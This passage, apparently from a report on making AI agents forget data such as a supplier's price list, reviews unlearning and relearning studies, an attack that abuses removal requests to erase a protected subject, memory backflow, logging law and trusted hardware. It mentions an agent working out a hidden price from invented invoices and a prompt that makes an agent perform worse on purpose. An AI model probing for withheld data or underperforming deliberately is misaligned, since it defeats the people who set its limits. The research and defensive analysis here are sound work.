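Their remedy, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective, so training has to make its changes elsewhere. They tested it on Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using the cyberattack questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent.

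| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| The same, with SAM instead of minor components | 26.2% | 28.5% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values, and CIR filters widely shared directions out of each update to the weights. The new minor-components method did little when added to RMU alone, but produced a large gain when added to MLP Breaking and CIR. Even with that combination, SAM, a rival technique designed to find changes that survive small shifts in the weights, did better on the cyberattack questions. The minor-components method did better than SAM on biological hazards, with 26.4 percent against 31.4 percent after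 relearning, and on the dates of historical events, with 30.9 percent against 36.9 percent. The model's general knowledge was almost unaffected in all three tests.

This is an improvement on 2024, when relearning undid nearly all of the removal. But the evidence comes from models with eight or nine billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a cleverly worded prompt or compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware would restore the knowledge.

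Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. The new unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) and its main rival both became less effective when researchers trained the models on the forgotten material just once. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other models in that study recovered very little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general behaviour. Low recovery is therefore evidence of successful unlearning only if somebody has checked that the model still works. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

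Relearning can happen even if a company never releases its weights. If the company removes a supplier's prices from a model in September and fine-tunes the same model in December on new transcripts about that supplier, the fine-tuning could unintentionally restore the old prices. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks also undid some unlearning. The company should therefore test for the old prices again after every update.

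### When removal damages something else

The shared directions cause a second problem because other knowledge also depends on them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that an attacker could exploit this. Suppose a model's provider accepts requests to remove companies, people or other subjects. The attacker wants the model to forget a target subject that the provider would refuse to remove, so the attacker searches for removable subjects whose activations overlap with the target's and asks the provider to remove those. The provider removes them and checks that they are gone, but does not notice that the model has also forgotten the target.

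The researchers scored models from 0 to 1 on how correctly they answered questions about each subject. In the worst case, the score on the target, which nobody had asked to remove, fell from 0.85 to 0.28, while the score on unrelated subjects fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Across all settings, targets lost an average of 0.33, compared with 0.05 when the researchers requested the removal of the same number of randomly chosen subjects. The subjects chosen for the attack rarely looked related to the target, so a reviewer reading the requests would have had little reason for suspicion. The attacker could usually find the overlaps with a different model from the same family, without the provider's weights.

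After one such attack, a model that had correctly described Nintendo as a video game company could only repeat the word "known". It also complied when asked to present Nintendo as a provider of medical technology, which the original model had refused to do.

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the targets without bringing back the subjects that the provider had promised to remove. They looked for overlaps before unlearning and separated the shared activations afterward. The targets recovered most of their scores, but in some cases the removed subjects came back too. In one case, unlearning lowered the score for the removed subjects from 0.83 to 0.29, and the repair raised it to 0.59. In the Nintendo models and the others they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the provider could not fully restore the targets and also keep the subjects fully removed.

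A company that removes one supplier's prices from its agent's weights may unintentionally make the agent unreliable about a different supplier. It may not notice for some time, because the damaged models usually still answered fluently.

### Starting from clean weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer a reason why adjusting a finished model works so poorly. They trained some small language models on English and Korean, and others on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs matched almost perfectly. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Yet when the researchers trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the English-only model. They got the same result with arithmetic, when they tried to remove multiplication and division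 but keep addition and subtraction.

By contrast, a model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model was then about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Both imitators produced the same outputs, but the first had started from weights that already contained knowledge of Korean.

This suggests a practical method. Engineers first use ordinary, fragile unlearning to stop the model from expressing the knowledge. They then train a fresh model on that model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learns to imitate the old one's behavior without picking up the knowledge it suppresses. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the distilled model was much harder to retrain than one that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model trained on filtered data.

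Distilling into entirely new weights costs a great deal, so the researchers also tried damaging the old ones and repairing them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

With α at 0, the model doesn't change, and with both α and β at 1, it starts from scratch. Damaging the model more leaves less of the unwanted knowledge to recover, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Most of these tests used models with about 100 million parameters, and training a large model would still be very expensive even with a saving of 20 to 40 percent. The method makes most sense for developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run and can add an unlearning step first.

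Filtering the data before training gives better assurance because it leaves nothing to remove. For a general-purpose model, this means finding every relevant document among trillions of words, whereas Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01 percent of the data. Filtering is much easier for a company that trains on its own transcripts, because it knows which sessions opened the price list. It can leave out those sessions and later ones that used notes from them. Filtering does not help with a secret that nobody recognized as one until after training.

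For that case, the company can keep the new knowledge in a part of the model that it can later remove. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for organizations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organization takes a common public model and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own documents. The combined model sends each piece of text to the experts that suit it. An organization that changes its mind can have its expert removed, and the others still work without retraining.

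A single company can do something similar on a smaller scale by freezing its main model and training a small set of additional weights for each supplier. If a supplier objects, the company deletes that supplier's set. The deletion takes seconds, and it is exact as long as no other part of the model has trained on the supplier's data. Lessons that apply to all suppliers are harder to handle, because the company must either train them into each set separately or put them in shared weights that it cannot cleanly remove. Anyone who kept a copy of a deleted set can also add it back to the model.

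### Weights, memory and tools together

An agent can still obtain a fact from its long-term memory or tools after the fact has been completely removed from its model's weights. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built AUBench, a benchmark that tests whole agents across all three channels. Its facts concern 200 invented authors, so no model could have learned them before the experiment. The researchers trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on all the authors, then used unlearning to remove the facts about ten of them. They tested each model alone, with a memory system, with a search tool over a fixed set of local pages, and with both.

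They scored answers by how many words these shared with a reference answer. Before unlearning, Llama scored 50 percent and Qwen 44 percent on forgotten and retained authors alike. Afterward, the strongest unlearning method for each model gave these results:

| Model and authors | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, forgotten authors | 27.0% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 15.8% |
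| Llama, retained authors | 34.4% | 46.9% | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen, forgotten authors | 16.8% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, retained authors | 19.1% | 48.8% | 18.7% | 63.0% |

The method used on Qwen reverses training on the forgotten answers while keeping other predictions close to their original values. When the researchers tested the model alone, this method looked like the best of three. In the complete agent, it scored highest of the three on the forgotten authors, which was the worst result. An auditor who tested only the model would have picked this method.

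It is less clear why the scores rose. Lin and colleagues write that memory restored access to the forgotten facts. But according to a caption in the same paper, neither the memory nor the search pages contained any record of the forgotten authors, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of pages for all 200 authors. If the caption is right, the memory may have helped mainly by supplying similarly styled notes about other authors, which increased the number of matching words. The published results also include no agent trained without the ten authors, although the benchmark's design calls for one, so it is unknown what an agent with no knowledge of them would score.

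The results with the search tool do not show that agents look forgotten facts up again. Search lowered the scores on both the forgotten and the retained authors for every method. Qwen often returned nothing, and with one method it left 58 percent of the questions about forgotten authors blank. In the complete agent that scored 36.9 percent, Qwen used the search tool on only one question in 200. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on the retained authors limit what anyone can conclude about whether agents recover forgotten facts through tools.

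*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "backflow" to describe how the channels can refill one another. Suppose the company removes the price from the model but overlooks a note in the agent's memory. The agent retrieves the note and mentions the price in a new transcript, and the next training run puts it back in the weights. Conversely, if the company clears the memory but not the weights, the agent may produce the price from the model during a later task and save it as a new note. An administrator who finds that note will see a date after the deletion and no link to any deleted record.

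The remedy cleans both the memory and the weights, beginning with the memory. The software blocks the deleted records from retrieval and removes the summaries that came from them. It then trains the model so that its answers to the questions it is meant to forget resemble those of a model with random weights, while training it normally on everything else. If the software started with the weights, the model could relearn the secret from whatever the memory still supplied.

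The researchers tested this on a medical agent built on an eight-billion-parameter model, with a memory of 2,000 entries. The agent had to forget 100 exam questions. The researchers also scored how well an outsider could tell from the model's behaviour which questions it had trained on, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance.

| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on forgotten questions | Outsider's success |
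|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory worked best, although most of the benefit came from cleaning the weights. Wang and colleagues report a case study of a fact moving from memory to weights and back, but these larger experiments compare agents at a single point in time and do not trace that loop. How often backflow happens in practice is therefore unknown. Backflow would require regular training on transcripts, or a model that has learned the secret well enough to write it down unprompted.

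The results also show how an agent can forget too much. After cleaning, the agent correctly answered 92.5 percent of comparable exam questions it had never seen, but only 73 percent of the 100 questions it had been made to forget. Those 100 questions test ordinary medical knowledge, so an agent that had never seen them should presumably do about as well on them as on the others. Somebody who noticed the lower score could work out which questions the company had wanted the agent to forget.

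### Looking the fact up again

Unlearning changes the model but leaves the source of the information in place. An agent that needs the supplier's price for a task and doesn't find it in its weights or memory will search for it. If the price list is still in a shared folder, the agent can open it with one tool call and undo months of work on the weights. The price then enters the context, and the agent may save a note about it to long-term memory before the session ends.

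Searching for the price does not violate the standard of counterfactual forgetting, because an agent that had never seen the price would have searched for it too. Even a model retrained from scratch, which satisfies the strictest definition of unlearning, can still look up the missing information if its tools give it access.

In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that deleting a memory is not enough, because the agent may acquire it again. Their method leaves the weights unchanged, deletes the relevant memories and adds a prompt that steers the agent away from the forgotten material. In one example, a self-driving car has learned where certain private homes are, and an owner asks for that knowledge to be erased. The prompt then keeps the car from going back there. When an agent has to forget a whole environment, they prompt it to perform worse there on purpose, as if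 it had never been there.

Such a prompt may well keep a cooperative agent from searching, but it has the same weaknesses as any other ban on use. It also has to identify what the agent should avoid. An agent instructed never to look up a particular supplier's prices learns that the prices exist and that somebody considers them important, and an instruction to stay away from a particular house reveals its location to anyone who reads the prompt.

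The company can prevent this by closing the source. If it removes the agent from the vault's access list and moves the price list out of the shared folder, a search finds nothing, whatever the agent intends. As with a replay, the company should therefore revoke access before it starts unlearning and keep it revoked afterward. This works only for sources the company controls. If the supplier publishes its prices on its own website, the company has no permission to withdraw, and an agent with a web browser can look them up again in seconds.

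## Limiting in advance what an agent keeps

Replay, deletion and unlearning all begin after the agent has read the price list, and each depends on somebody finding the copies. The company can avoid much of that work by deciding, before the agent starts work, what it may read, where it may write and how long it may keep anything. These limits are fairly easy to set up at that stage, but each one prevents only some copies and takes away something the agent might have used.

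### Which copies each limit prevents

The company can first limit which parts of a record the agent receives. Under the principle of data minimisation, which EU law applies to personal data, an organisation handles only the data that its purpose requires. To check an invoice, the agent needs the order number and the agreed total, so the vault can send those two fields and withhold the account code and the price list. A withheld field never enters the agent's context, so the agent can't copy it into notes or messages, though it can still copy the two fields it receives.

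The vault could send even less by replying only whether the charge on an invoice the agent submits exceeds the agreed price. But an agent could combine several answers to find the price. If the price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, ten invented invoices are enough, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The vault should therefore accept only invoices that a supplier has really sent, or limit the number of questions. Minimisation also requires somebody to know which fields a task needs, and resolving a disputed invoice may require the price list that the company held back.

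The company can also start a new agent for each task and end it when the task is over. This restores the reset between tasks that Ding and colleagues describe in older agents. Tuesday's agent then starts without Monday's context, though it may still find a file that Monday's agent saved, and the provider may still hold Monday's transcript. An agent also still accumulates context during its task, so tasks have to be small. If "manage this supplier's account" counts as one task, the agent could run for a year.

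A ban on writing to long-term memory stops an agent from passing notes between sessions only if it covers every place where the agent can write now and read later. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that an AI system no longer needs, partly so that the system does not reuse tool outputs from earlier sessions. Removing the memory tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it, but an agent without the tool can still save the account code in a shared folder, put it in a calendar entry or email it to an inbox that the agent reads every morning.

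Some agents need to remember things between sessions, and the company can set expiry dates for those memories. Expiry dates also prevent ordinary mistakes. Ding and colleagues warn that an old memory can override a fresh observation when nothing marks the memory as expired. The software deletes a note when it expires, but the agent may already have used the same information in a newer note. Suppose the price list expires on 30 June. On 29 June, the agent writes a profile of the supplier, which expires after the usual 90 days. The prices can then remain in the profile until 27 September.

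The software can prevent this by giving each new note the earliest expiry date of anything in the model's context when it wrote the note. No note then outlasts the information behind it, however often the agent summarises. The drawback is that if a single item in the context is due to expire tomorrow, every note the agent writes while it is there will also expire by tomorrow.

An agent may also work for several people or organisations. If it keeps a separate memory for each, it won't find one client's prices while negotiating for another, but it can still use those prices when it works for the first client. The sessions have to be separate too, because an agent that opens both memories in one session has both sets of prices in its context. Separation also stops useful lessons from carrying over. If the agent learns from one client's work that the tax office rejects scanned forms, it will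 have to learn this again for the next client.

### Why a context window is not a retention limit

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. As a session grows, software may drop old messages to make room, but this does not guarantee that the agent will lose the account code. The model may repeat the code in any message it writes while the code is in context, and that newer message can remain after the original is dropped. In Ohrimenko's example, a user's city remained in context this way beyond the five-message window.

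Suppose the model sees only the last five messages, and each new message has a 30 percent chance of repeating the code while it is in view. The code disappears only when five messages in a row omit it. After each mention, the chance of this is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the code appears about six times on average before it is gone. With a window of 20 messages, the chance falls to 0.08 percent, and the average rises to more than 1,200 mentions. Real agents don't repeat facts at random, but the calculation shows how quickly a fact can become nearly permanent as the window grows.

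Many agents are also designed to replace old turns with summaries when a session grows long, and these summaries preserve facts from the earlier turns. If an agent's job is to pay a supplier, a good summary may well include the account code.

### What forgetting costs a working agent

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, measured what agents lose when software deletes their history as they work. They tested two bug-fixing agents: Trae, which has a file viewer, an editor and a command line, and Mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line. Both ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted the same 100 tasks. Each task was based on a real bug report, and hidden tests checked each repair.

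In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the tool's output. The researchers deleted 25 to 100 percent of the reasoning, the tool output or the whole turn. They removed either complete items, leaving a short note in their place, or scattered fragments of text. Delayed deletion always left the agent's last two turns intact, while immediate deletion happened before the model's next call, so the agent never saw a deleted output. There were 42 combinations, and with five undisturbed runs of every task for comparison, the study included 9,400 runs.

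Here is how many of the 100 tasks the agents solved when the software removed complete items:

| What the software deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, delayed | Mini-SWE-agent, immediate | Trae, delayed | Trae, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Half of the tool outputs | 73 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| All tool output | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
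| Whole turns | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Across all the combinations, delayed deletion significantly reduced the number of solved tasks in only 5 of 42 comparisons, while immediate deletion, which keeps the agent from ever seeing an output, did so in 19. After having two turns to use an output, an agent can mostly manage without it. When whole turns were deleted immediately, Trae spent every run listing the same folder until it ran out of turns. Mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 tasks without seeing any tool output. It may have guessed the repairs from the bug reports, or the model may have memorised them in training, since they are public.

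Removing reasoning did little harm to performance, but it is a poor way to make an agent forget. The model still had the tool outputs it had drawn its conclusions from, and it wrote more reasoning to compensate, up to about twice the normal amount per turn with the delay and five times without it. If the company deletes the agent's remark that a supplier is cheap but leaves the price list in its context, the agent can reach the same conclusion again. The comparison with removing tool output is also uneven, because reasoning takes up far less text.

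When the software deleted tool output, the agents often retrieved it again, rereading deleted outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as outputs they still had. Deleting all tool output after the delay made the typical run 19 percent longer for Mini-SWE-agent and 73 percent longer for Trae. So the agents kept solving the tasks partly because they still had access to the files. Deletion alone would do little for a company whose agent can still open the vault. If the company also revokes access, it should expect the agent's work to suffer more than these figures suggest, because the agent can't recover what it needs.

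The two-turn limit was also short. When Mini-SWE-agent reread something in the undisturbed runs, it had typically last seen it 6 turns earlier. For Trae, the typical gap was 12 turns. A longer limit would spare the agent some of this work, but it would also give the agent more time to use a secret.

Deletion did not save money either. Providers charge much less for cached text, but changing old text means paying full price for everything after it. Assuming that cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that deletion was not cheaper than leaving the history alone in any of the 42 delayed comparisons, and was significantly more expensive in 26.

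Suppose the company deletes 5,000 tokens from an agent's 50,000-token history, and 30,000 tokens come after the deleted ones. The next request costs more, by the price of 26,500 new tokens, because the provider has to process those 30,000 again. Every request after that saves the price of 500. The company would need 53 more requests to break even, but the typical undisturbed run in the study lasted only 32 turns with one agent and 43 with the other. Deleting several items together should cost less than deleting them one at a time, although the study did not test this.

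The study used one model and one kind of work, and its deletions were random. Choosing what to delete more carefully might do less damage. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which memories to remove when an agent exceeds a fixed token budget. The software could drop the oldest memory, the least recently used one, a random one or those whose importance had faded, condense related memories into a summary, or combine these methods. The score covered how coherent the agent's story stayed, whether it met its goals, what it remembered about other people, how well it protected private details and what it cost to run. In 300 simulations with five budgets, the combined method scored highest, at about 0.911.

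This suggests that an agent with limited memory can still work well if the software selects sensibly what to keep. But the single score combines privacy with usefulness, so a company can't use it to tell how often a secret stayed in memory. A budget also limits size, as a context window does, and a twelve-digit account code takes up almost no room. Alqithami's design gives each memory a sensitivity rating that can count against keeping it, but this helps with an account code only if the software rates the code as sensitive.

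### When the law requires a record

An investigator may later need information that the agent has forgotten, either to test whether a price list influenced the agent or to explain a payment.

The EU's AI Act will make some records compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems.

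These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants is.

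Article 12 mostly leaves open how much of what an agent reads must go into a log. It requires the input itself only in special cases, such as when a remote facial recognition system finds a match. Logs for other systems could perhaps note only that the agent opened a certain record at 10:42 and leave out the record's contents. Some lawyers and researchers want logs to contain more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what, or who was supposed to check it.

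A log can reveal the account code even if it stores only a hash, the one-way fingerprint that programmers often substitute for a secret. There are only a trillion twelve-digit codes, so a graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in under two minutes. To prevent this, the company would need to mix a secret key into each hash and keep that key away from the agent.

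A court can also order a company to keep what it had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them at users' request. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but OpenAI made no commitment. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

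OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but a court ordered it to preserve them. Lightcap (2025) explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most customers of OpenAI's programming interface, but not its enterprise and education customers. It did not affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their text. A court can order a company to keep data it had promised to delete, but only if the company stored the data in the first place.

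OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the settlement that the court approved in October required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from certain listed accounts.

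Logs that a company keeps for one purpose can also reach new readers. In March 2026, the judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it had installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). These are not necessarily the chats that users had deleted. Deleting logs is also risky. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, and one of their lawyers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A company with a retention limit should therefore be able to suspend it for particular records once a lawsuit begins.

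### Records that the agent cannot read

The company may be able to satisfy both demands by keeping a full record where the agent can't read it. Counterfactual forgetting concerns how the agent behaves, and a log that never reaches the agent can't change its behaviour. OpenAI did something similar with the preserved chats, which Lightcap said were kept in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

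Encryption can enforce the separation. A logging program outside the agent encrypts each entry with a public key, which can't decrypt it. Investigators keep the matching private key on a machine the agent can't reach, so the agent can't read the log even if it finds the file. The company can use a new pair of keys each month and destroy each private key after six months, or later if a court requires it. Destroying a private key makes that month's entries unreadable, including in every backup.

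The record can still get back to the agent. An engineer might include old logs in the next training run, or a support worker might paste an entry into a chat to ask the agent what went wrong. An investigator who wants to reproduce a suspicious negotiation has to give the price list to a copy of the agent. That copy then knows the prices as well as the original did, so the investigator should run it without any outside connection and shut it down when the test is over.

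The overseer may also be an AI agent, since people can't read every log. If a monitoring agent reads the account code in a log and can also send messages, the company has moved the problem to another agent. The limits from earlier in this section apply to the monitor too. It could be short-lived, with no long-term memory and only one tool, which reports a suspicious entry by number without repeating its contents.

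Keeping records from the agent works well when the company is worried about what the agent can do, but less well when somebody objects to the information existing at all. A ChatGPT user who deleted a conversation about an illness presumably did not want lawyers to be able to read it, even if no model ever would. The supplier may also want its prices gone from the company's files, not just from the agent's memory. Destroying the private key would achieve that if the company had kept no other copy, but unless the company can prove the deletion, the supplier has to trust that it happened.

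## Proving that an agent has forgotten

Suppose the company destroys the private key, deletes every note that mentions the prices and shuts down the agent that read them. The supplier sees none of this. Reciting the prices would prove that the company still had them, but staying silent can't prove that it doesn't, because a company with a hidden copy would stay silent too. A supplier that doesn't expect to be able to check the deletion may refuse to send its prices in the first place, even to a company that would have kept its word.

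### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Arrow's paradox about selling information arises from the same doubt. Say an engineer has designed a process that would be worth $100 million to a manufacturer. The manufacturer won't pay before it sees the design and needn't pay afterwards. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might base its offer on what similar information had been worth in the past. But if the manufacturer offers every inventor the average, those with the best designs will keep them, and the average will fall. Schlegel and Sun (2025) warn in *Conditional Recall* that this can continue until only worthless information is left for sale.

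The engineer could safely show the whole design to a buyer who was certain to forget it unless he paid. People can't guarantee that they will forget, but an agent might be able to.

### Forgetting as a move in a game

Schlegel and Sun represent the ability to forget as a pill, X, that a player can take once. They start from a game of perfect recall and add the pill as an extra move. Taking it merges some of the player's information sets, so that the player can no longer tell certain situations apart. Let *h* and *h*′ be two situations after the player has taken the pill, and let *h*∖X and *h*′∖X be the same situations without it. Then:

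if the player can tell *h* from *h*′, the player could also tell *h*∖X from *h*′∖X.

The pill can therefore only remove knowledge, and what the player forgets does not come back later. He still knows that he took the pill, and the other players see him take it.

In one example, a spy wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and checks the list. If it likes the list, its officers keep their memory of it and the spy keeps the money. If not, the officers take a pill that makes them forget the list, and the KGB gets its money back. The KGB gains nothing by pretending to be disappointed, because its officers would then have to forget the names.

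Schlegel and Sun prove no general theorem about when forgetting helps, and argue from examples instead. One of these shows that a seller can gain by forgetting her customers. A pharmacist meets the same customer on two days. He wants one dose a day, and all she knows is that he values it at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If she remembers the first day, a purchase tells her that he values the dose highly, and she will raise the price. He expects this and holds back. In equilibrium she charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. A customer who values the dose at 0.6 or more buys on both days and pays 0.9 in total. One who values it between 0.3 and 0.6 waits and pays 0.3 on the second day. Her average revenue is

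0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the seller is sure to forget a customer, he has no reason to hold back from buying. She charges 0.5 each day, half of all customers buy on both days, and she earns an average of 0.50 per customer over the two days.

An agent that forgets on command is not always better for the other side, because forgetting can also give the agent a bargaining advantage. Suppose a rug seller asks $10,000 for a rug that he values at $2,000, and a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 offers $4,000. Normally each pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to give in. But if the buyer takes a pill in front of the seller that keeps him from knowing how long they have been bargaining, the seller can't wear him down by waiting, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000.

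In all these cases the other side sees the player take the pill. A buyer who only pretended to swallow it would get the money back and keep the names.

### Negotiating inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory should be unreadable even to the people who run the machine. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose putting the whole negotiation inside one. The name combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement. For the engineer and the manufacturer, it would work like this:

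1. Both sides agree to send agents. If either refuses, the engineer discloses nothing.
2. The manufacturer gives its agent a budget, and the engineer gives hers the design.
3. Inside the protected hardware, the engineer's agent shows the design to the manufacturer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
4. Each agent either accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the program releases the design to the manufacturer and the payment to the engineer. If either exits, or time runs out, the program deletes the session.

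Suppose the engineer could earn $40 million from the design on her own. A deal creates an extra $60 million, which the agents split equally, so she gets $70 million and the manufacturer keeps $30 million. In general, if the seller could realise a fraction α of the value alone, her share is (1 + α)/2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with secure hardware and agents that faithfully serve their owners, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium. Without the hardware, the engineer keeps her design to herself and earns $40 million, and the manufacturer gets nothing.

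The agents can make some mistakes without ruining the arrangement, because the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. Insecure hardware is a bigger threat. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that no fewer than *k* of them can reconstruct it. If *k* providers conspire to steal a secret worth ω, and each pays a penalty *C* if somebody detects them, which happens with probability *p*, the theft doesn't pay as long as

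(1 − *p*) × ω/*k* ≤ *p* × *C*.

With *k* at 3, *p* at 4.4 percent and *C* at $7.5 billion, this protects secrets worth up to about $1 billion. The paper calls these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the penalty looks high, since it assumes one detected breach would destroy a provider's entire protected-computing business. If a provider lost only a tenth of that, the limit would be about $100 million.

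The engineer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. In an example from the same paper, a buyer asks for proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and ends up with an elephant, which fits that description. The proven statement can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, merely learning that somebody had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have saved rival programs from many dead ends.

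### Buyers that inspect and forget

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) used a simulated market to test whether language models could inspect information before buying it. Sellers' agents offered passages from 725 research papers, and buyers' agents had questions to answer on a limited budget. A buyer's agent read the offered passages and chose which to pay for, and the rest were removed from its memory. It could base follow-up questions only on passages it had bought, so rejected passages could not influence its later searches.

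When the agents could read a passage before buying instead of seeing only its title, GPT-4 bought only the best passage about 17 percent more often, and Llama 2 about 18 percent more often. GPT-3.5 improved by only 5 percent. Agents that could read before buying also gave better answers for the same money. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about $50. Newer models would presumably judge passages better. But the market's own software made the agents forget, so a real seller would have had to trust whoever ran it.

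### What attestation shows

Attestation is meant to replace that trust with verification. When the protected hardware loads a program, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the chip. The engineer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the published program, which she or an expert has read. She sends the design only if both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only that program can open it.

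So the engineer gets her evidence before the program has anything to forget. She knows it will delete a rejected design because its code allows nothing else. This doesn't help a company whose agent read a price list on an ordinary server in March. Attestation in September can show which program is running then, but not what happened to the copies of the list made since March.

Attestation has limits even when it is set up in advance. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the protected hardware in AMD's server chips, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the program writes the negotiation to an outside error log before deleting it, the attestation will still be valid and the log will survive. Attestation also covers only one program, not the email in which the engineer sent the same design to a colleague at the manufacturer. If the agents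 call a language model on somebody else's server, that server gets a copy too, so the model also has to run inside protected hardware. This seems practical, since Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which the protection on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduced performance by no more than 7 percent.

The program's answer can also reveal information. After a failed negotiation, the manufacturer is told only that there was no deal. But if it had instructed its agent to pay up to $80 million for a design that met its needs, it may conclude that the design fell short or that the engineer wanted more money. A manufacturer that could repeat the negotiation with different instructions would learn something each time, like the agent that works out a price by submitting invented invoices.

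A one-time program would prevent such repetition, because it runs on a single input and then destroys its secrets. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. Software alone can't do this, because anyone could copy the program and run each copy once. Protected hardware can, if it keeps a count of runs that the machine's owner can't reset. Otherwise the owner could save the machine's encrypted state, run the program, restore that state and run the program again.

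### When the hardware fails

All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In late 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment to defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes but requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. SC Media reports that it can extract the keys used for attestation and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

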